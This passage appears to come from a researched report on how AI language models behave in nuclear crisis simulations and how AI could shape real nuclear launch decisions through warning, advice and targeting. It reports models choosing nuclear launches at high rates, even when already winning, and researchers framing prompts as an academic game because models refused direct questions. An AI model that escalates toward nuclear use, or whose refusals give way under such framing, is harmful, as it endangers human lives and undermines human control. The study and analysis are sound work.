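| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English / Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English / Japanese | GPT-5.2, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, and can win only by launching | 97% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
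| Level with the opponent | 93% / 17% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning easily without launching | 40% / 0% | 53% / 13% | 100% / 97% |

Japanese made a large difference only to models that sometimes did not launch in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language. Switching from English to another language could also make a model launch more often. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was already winning, it launched in 53 per cent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

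Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the easily won game in English or Japanese and, separately, told it which of the two languages to reason in. When the question was in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs if it reasoned in English and 37 per cent if it reasoned in Japanese. The question was identical in both cases, so a faulty translation cannot explain the difference.

The order to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate in the same English game from 40 to 93 per cent, although it was only one sentence and gave no new information about the crisis. Treating any single launch rate as a fixed property of a model is therefore risky.

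Claude often brought up the human cost when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have contributed to this. That is plausible, but Touchent could not inspect the training data, and no model mentioned either city. In English, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral language may have caused the restraint, or both may have had the same cause.

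Touchent's instructions described the exercise as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model might treat a launch in the game as harmless but refuse to recommend a real one.

### Why the models escalate

The researchers disagree about whether escalation comes mainly from the models, the texts that companies train them on, or the games.

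Payne attributes the behavior mainly to the models themselves, because they behaved differently under the same rules. Other studies support this. When the country in Touchent's simulation was already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did. Payne suspects that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the pressure became great enough. GPT-4-Base is consistent with this, since it had no RLHF and escalated most in the 2024 study. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, and outsiders cannot see how each was trained.

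Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts for models' failure to de-escalate. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter adversaries. Officials express their doubts in private, so few of those doubts appear in the texts models learn from.

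This could explain why models from several companies escalate, since those companies train on much of the same writing. It could also explain the Japanese results, if texts in different languages treat nuclear weapons differently. But shared training texts do not easily explain why the models differ so much from one another, or why the same model can be restrained in one game and aggressive in the next.

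League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of the goals the game gives them. The researchers, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players act as two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. The players began using nuclear weapons after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

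League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge is too few to settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. A list with ten nuclear actions might itself make nuclear weapons seem like a normal part of the game.

GPT-5.2's record supports the view that the game matters a great deal.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
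|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached 450 or more in one of six |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached 450 or more in eight of eight |
| Touchent's board game | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| The benchmark's escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

The rows measure different things in different settings, but the gaps between them are too large for a fixed tendency in the model to explain. The goals and rules are the most likely cause, though the model also matters, since other models responded differently to the same game. The evidence that the training texts are responsible is the weakest so far, mainly because nobody has tested this directly.

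If goals do cause much of the escalation, that is only partly reassuring. A game that rewards escalation may exaggerate what a model would do elsewhere, but real governments have goals too. An officer who asks a model for advice will usually tell it what the government wants to achieve, such as settling a dispute on its own terms.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose a test that uses one scenario and one fixed version of a model, so that an update can't affect the results. Red would either receive a goal or set its own, and the players would either choose moves from a list or write their own, which makes four versions of the game. With 100 runs of each, the researchers would probably detect a difference in nuclear use as large as that between 20 and 40 per cent. People who didn't know which goal Red had received should decide whether a written move counted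 as nuclear.

This would separate the effect of the goals from the effect of the list of moves. The researchers could measure the effect of the model by repeating all four versions with two more models, for a total of 1,200 runs.

Testing the effect of the training texts is harder, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model from scratch. They could instead take a downloadable model and further train three copies of it. One would be trained on classic works on nuclear threats, one on texts about ending wars and accepting defeat, and one on the same amount of unrelated text. All three would then play the same game.

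| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The same model with a given goal and with its own | More nuclear use with the given goal |
| The list of moves | The same model with a list and with its own words | More nuclear use with the list |
| The model | Different models in the same game | Large differences in all four versions |
| The training texts | The three retrained copies | More nuclear use after reading about threats than after reading about ending wars |

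If the three copies behaved alike, the training texts could still be influencing their behavior, because a little extra training may not undo what a model learned from trillions of words. A clear difference between the copies would be much stronger evidence about the texts' influence.

The effect of a goal may also depend on the model. For example, the same goal might raise nuclear use from 5 to 60 per cent in one model and from 0 to 5 per cent in another. A military would then have to test each model with the goals its officers were likely to set. It could also instruct the model to settle the dispute without using nuclear weapons, and check whether the model still followed that instruction when it was losing on the last turn before a deadline.

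## How a model could shape a nuclear launch decision

In the simulations, a model's choice to launch a nuclear strike took effect at once, but in reality only the president can order American nuclear use. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that armed forces already use models to advise their strategists. A model could therefore affect a launch decision by changing what leaders believe is happening and which responses they consider.

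### From sensor to order

American nuclear command and control must ensure that forces can always carry out a president's order and never launch without one, as *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains. These two requirements are in tension. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the system has about 250 parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

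If a hostile state launched missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rockets within minutes of liftoff, and radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would then track the missiles. The warning system uses two independent sources based on different physical principles because a fault that causes a false reading from a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one from a radar as well.

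Officers assess the warning in a series of secure conferences, which bring in the president, the defence secretary and the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) estimates that they would have 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only a few minutes for a launch from a nearby submarine.

The president chooses from options that planners prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos. The crews check that the message is genuine, and no one can launch alone. Most American nuclear weapons also have an electronic lock that needs a further code.

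The president doesn't have to decide before the missiles land, because submarines hidden at sea would probably survive. American plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and waiting out the attack. The United States deliberately doesn't reveal which it would choose.

### Where AI could enter

Software has helped with warning since the 1950s, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI. Newer models could combine data from many more sensors and rule out false signals, such as sunlight reflected from a satellite. But Hays points out that while today's main warning satellites have passed a strict nuclear certification, many of the cheaper ones now going into orbit have not. If a model merges all the data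 into one "high confidence" assessment, a general may not notice that it rests on three uncertified satellites and no radar.

No sensor can detect intent. If a rival moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, it may be preparing an attack, holding an exercise or protecting the missiles from an attack it fears. A language model could process thousands of intercepts, speeches and reports and estimate which explanation is most likely. But Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is very little data from real nuclear crises, so a model trained on other kinds of crisis may misinterpret the signals.

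A model could also draft the president's options. Strategic Command already adapts its plans as a crisis develops, and a model could do this faster. But in Payne's games the models never chose a concession, and if a model left out the option to wait, the president might not notice.

Automation is easiest to justify in missile defence, because interceptors have only minutes to hit a warhead and wasting one is far less serious than losing a city. But mistakes can still be deadly. Messmer recalls that American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision. Some radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so one error could affect both. A rival might also mistake an interceptor fired at nothing for an attacking missile.

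The least obvious way a model could contribute to a nuclear launch is by helping to select targets in a conventional war. Suppose the launcher in the orchard belongs to a nuclear-armed state and can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles. Software such as Maven ranks the launcher as the top target because it threatens nearby troops, and a commander approves the strike. If the attacker destroys ten such launchers in a night, the enemy may conclude that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and must use them soon. Rules about nuclear decisions would not apply to these strikes, because the attacker never decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

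Attacks on communications carry a similar risk. Hays notes that the American military mostly uses its nuclear-certified communications satellites for conventional operations. An enemy who jammed these satellites to disrupt a conventional campaign could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. A force could reduce this danger by marking nuclear-related targets in its database, as it does with hospitals, and requiring a much more senior officer to approve attacks on those targets.

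### What Strategic Command wants

Strategic Command wants AI in several of these places. In March 2025 its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also saw opportunities to bring AI into the architecture of nuclear systems. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in a speech covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that he wants to combine data from space sensors with other intelligence, detect signs of change before human analysts can, and use decision-support and wargaming tools to model missions quickly.

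Both commanders rule out letting AI make the launch decision itself. Correll said that AI would not replace people in key decisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, Cotton had already said in 2024 that his headquarters would never have a machine like the one that controls America's missiles in the film *WarGames*.

Cotton's 2025 testimony went further than most official promises. He said a human would be in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use, which should cover warning and advice as well as the launch. But an officer who reads a model's summary and passes it on without seeing the radar data is also in the loop. Other officials have promised less. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials said people would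 always be in "or at least on" the loop. A person on the loop can usually stop a process but doesn't have to approve it.

### Petrov's alarm and the arithmetic of rare events

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because a real attack would probably involve more missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had not been tested much. He treated the alert as false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

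Petrov was right to start from how unlikely an attack was. Suppose one warning assessment in a million concerns a real attack, and a system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 other assessments. In a million assessments, it will almost certainly catch the one attack but also give about 100 false alarms. Each alarm therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

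Even this example probably overstates the chance that an alarm is right, because it assumes too many attacks. If the system made one assessment a minute, it would make about 526,000 a year, and one attack per million assessments would mean an attack roughly every two years. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state, so the true rate must be much lower.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

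| Situation | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| One system, as above | 1% |
| The same system with false alarms cut to one in a million | 50% |
| Two such systems with independent errors, both giving an alarm | 99% |
| Two such systems, when a tenth of one's false alarms also set off the other | 9% |
| One system in a crisis, when one assessment in 1,000 concerns a real attack | 91% |

A second independent sensor helps more here than making the first one 100 times less prone to false alarms. The two systems together miss only slightly more attacks, about two in 1,000 instead of one. But most of the benefit disappears if they share even a tenth of their false alarms, which might happen if one AI model processed both the satellite and the radar data before anyone saw them.

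The last row shows why judging intent matters so much. The sensor is the same as in the first row, and only the likelihood of an attack has changed. A language model might misread an exercise as preparation for war and persuade staff that the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million. Staff would then believe that the next alarm was 91 per cent likely to be right, when the true figure was 1 per cent. The model would have caused this error even though the sensor worked as designed and the president made the decision.

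The language model might also have made Petrov's job harder. A bare report of five missiles looked odd to him. If the model had added a fluent paragraph explaining that they could be an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack, he might have doubted his own reasoning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this kind of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Automation bias would add to that false confidence.

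### What states have promised

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement is not binding, and Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

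Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 states, as policy rather than as a prohibition, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: how the weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision.

Congress has considered firmer rules. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) describes a bill from March that would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft defence bill but left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that month. The Arms Control Association reported that the House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed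 Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both chambers' bills. The ban will become law only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

| Commitment | Binding? | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover warning, advice or options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | No | Yes | No |
| Statements by seven nuclear-armed states | No | Yes, in varying forms | Not in general |
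| Cotton's 2025 testimony | No | Yes | Yes, if "informing" includes them |
| Section 1638 | A policy statement in law | Covers how people carry it out | Not named |
| Senate committee's June draft | Only if enacted | Yes | No |
| Gillibrand's bill | Only if enacted | Not its main aim | Nuclear targeting |

None of these commitments requires a leader to see evidence that a model has not processed, so a state could keep every promise in the table and still have a president whose only information about an attack came from one model. The commitments also do not cover conventional strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces.

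The pledges are still useful because they forbid the simplest and most dangerous form of delegation, and an official who opposed an automatic launch system could cite them. A pledge about advice would be harder to write. AI may influence nuclear decisions whether or not the people making them realise it, as speakers in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* heard at the start. A government cannot credibly promise to exclude that influence if it hasn't tried to trace it.

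### The case for automation

Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that it would give leaders more time. Suppose missiles will arrive in 30 minutes, staff need eight minutes to confirm the attack, and sending and carrying out an order takes seven. The president then has 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to three minutes, the president has 20. The same saving matters more with only 15 minutes' warning, when it would give the president five minutes instead of none. Hays and Messmer both think AI could help in this way. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* also favours a restricted role, but quotes retired general John Shanahan's warning that AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers by reducing human involvement.

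The extra minutes help only if the warning is right and the president uses them to question it. Some delays are also deliberate. Hays points out that designers made the electronic locks on weapons slow the process so that people could intervene.

Supporters of automating the retaliation itself fear that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they can respond. An enemy that believes this would work may be tempted to try it. They argue that an automatic system would remove the temptation, because killing the leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster weapons might force the United States to build such a system, with responses decided in advance.

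In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a nearly automatic launch system called Perimeter. It could send launch orders to the missile force if an attack destroyed the leadership, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. The United States had a more limited backup, a missile that could broadcast launch orders if other communications failed, but a person still had to give those orders.

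*Out of the Loop* (2025), an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, supports part of the argument. They asked British members of Parliament and members of the public about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear use. In some versions, an automated system would carry out the threat. Respondents tended to find these threats more credible and were more willing to back down. The reasoning is that an automated system would carry out the threat even if a leader may lose the nerve to start a nuclear war.

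Schwartz and Horowitz regard such systems as extremely dangerous, and their result helps to explain why. An automated threat is credible because nobody can stop it, which also makes it impossible to stop after a false alarm. Deterring deliberate attacks does not prevent false alarms caused by sunlight and clouds. The experiment also measured what people said about an imaginary crisis, whereas a real opponent would have to be convinced that the system existed and worked. That opponent might respond by automating its own forces, and then a single false alarm could start a war between two automated systems.

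A country with submarines that can survive an attack can guarantee retaliation more safely than by automating the launch. It can protect its submarines, spread out its command posts and decide in advance who takes over if the president dies. People can then wait until they are certain. The case for automation is stronger for a state whose forces or leaders are easier to destroy, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes an argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command while the United States does not. If AI ever made submarines easy to find, the American position would weaken too. Even then, automating the launch would trade the risk of losing the ability to retaliate for the risk of starting a war by mistake, and the arithmetic of false alarms suggests that this is a bad trade.

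### A missile and a phone call

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic, during contentious contract talks, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile if one were fired at the United States. A defence official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered, in effect, that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic said this was false, and that it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

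No public record of the conversation shows who is right. The official's version resembles Emil Michael's disputed account of the December meeting. Anthropic's version fits better with its two bans, on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, since shooting down an unmanned missile is neither.

If Amodei did give that answer, it was a bad one, because 15 to 30 minutes of warning leaves no time to negotiate a contract by telephone. But the story exaggerates a supplier's power. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is installed, so it could not have switched Claude off during the attack or removed a trained refusal in time to help. With a model supplied through a cloud service, as OpenAI's is, there is also a risk that the connection will fail.

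A language model would also probably have little to do in those minutes. Interceptors depend on radar tracking and specialised guidance software. A language model might summarise reports for the staff, who would have to manage without the summary if the model failed.

A military can deal with most of this beforehand. It can settle permitted uses in writing, test whether the model refuses realistic questions about missile attacks, and keep a copy of the model on its own computers. Most importantly, it can make sure that warning, decision and launch orders all work without the model, because a system that must always work cannot depend on being able to reach a company, whatever the company's views on war.

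### What would verify human control

Inspectors with the right clearances can fairly easily check that a person makes the final decision. They can confirm that no software holds the launch codes, that only people can send an order out of the command centre, and that two people must act before a weapon launches. They can repeat the inspection after every software update.

Checking that the person is in control is harder, because it means tracing what that person knows back to its source. Each warning and option would need a record of any model's part in it, like the one proposed earlier for strikes. Officers should be able to see the satellite and radar results before any model combines them. During an exercise, inspectors could then pick an item from the president's briefing and trace it back to the sensor.

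Exercises could also test whether people would overrule a model. As in the targeting trials proposed earlier, some teams would see the model's assessment first and others only after recording their own. Testers would mix realistic simulated attacks with false alarms. In each false alarm, the model would give persuasive reasons for reporting an attack while one independent sensor showed nothing. Even if the teams rejected every one of 60 staged false alarms, their true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent. They might also act differently in a real alert, because people in an exercise know that no missiles are coming.

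If the staff can't assess an attack or prepare options when testers switch the model off without warning, they depend on it, regardless of official policy.

Congress has already ordered similar reviews. The defence act for 2022 required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command systems, aimed partly at risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. A separate law requires a yearly assessment of how well the command systems would withstand cyberattacks. Lawmakers could require both to cover AI's influence on warnings and options, and could receive the classified results.

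Verification between rivals is much less promising. No nuclear power is likely to let another inspect its warning software, because an inspection would reveal how to deceive it, and an update could change the software after the inspectors left. Messmer suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss the role of AI in their systems as part of wider talks on strategic stability. They could begin by describing which tasks they do not give to AI, how many people must act before a launch, and whether their warning sensors remain independent. The other side could not check most of these claims, but spies might expose a false one, and a state that had described its procedures in detail would have more to explain if the description proved false.
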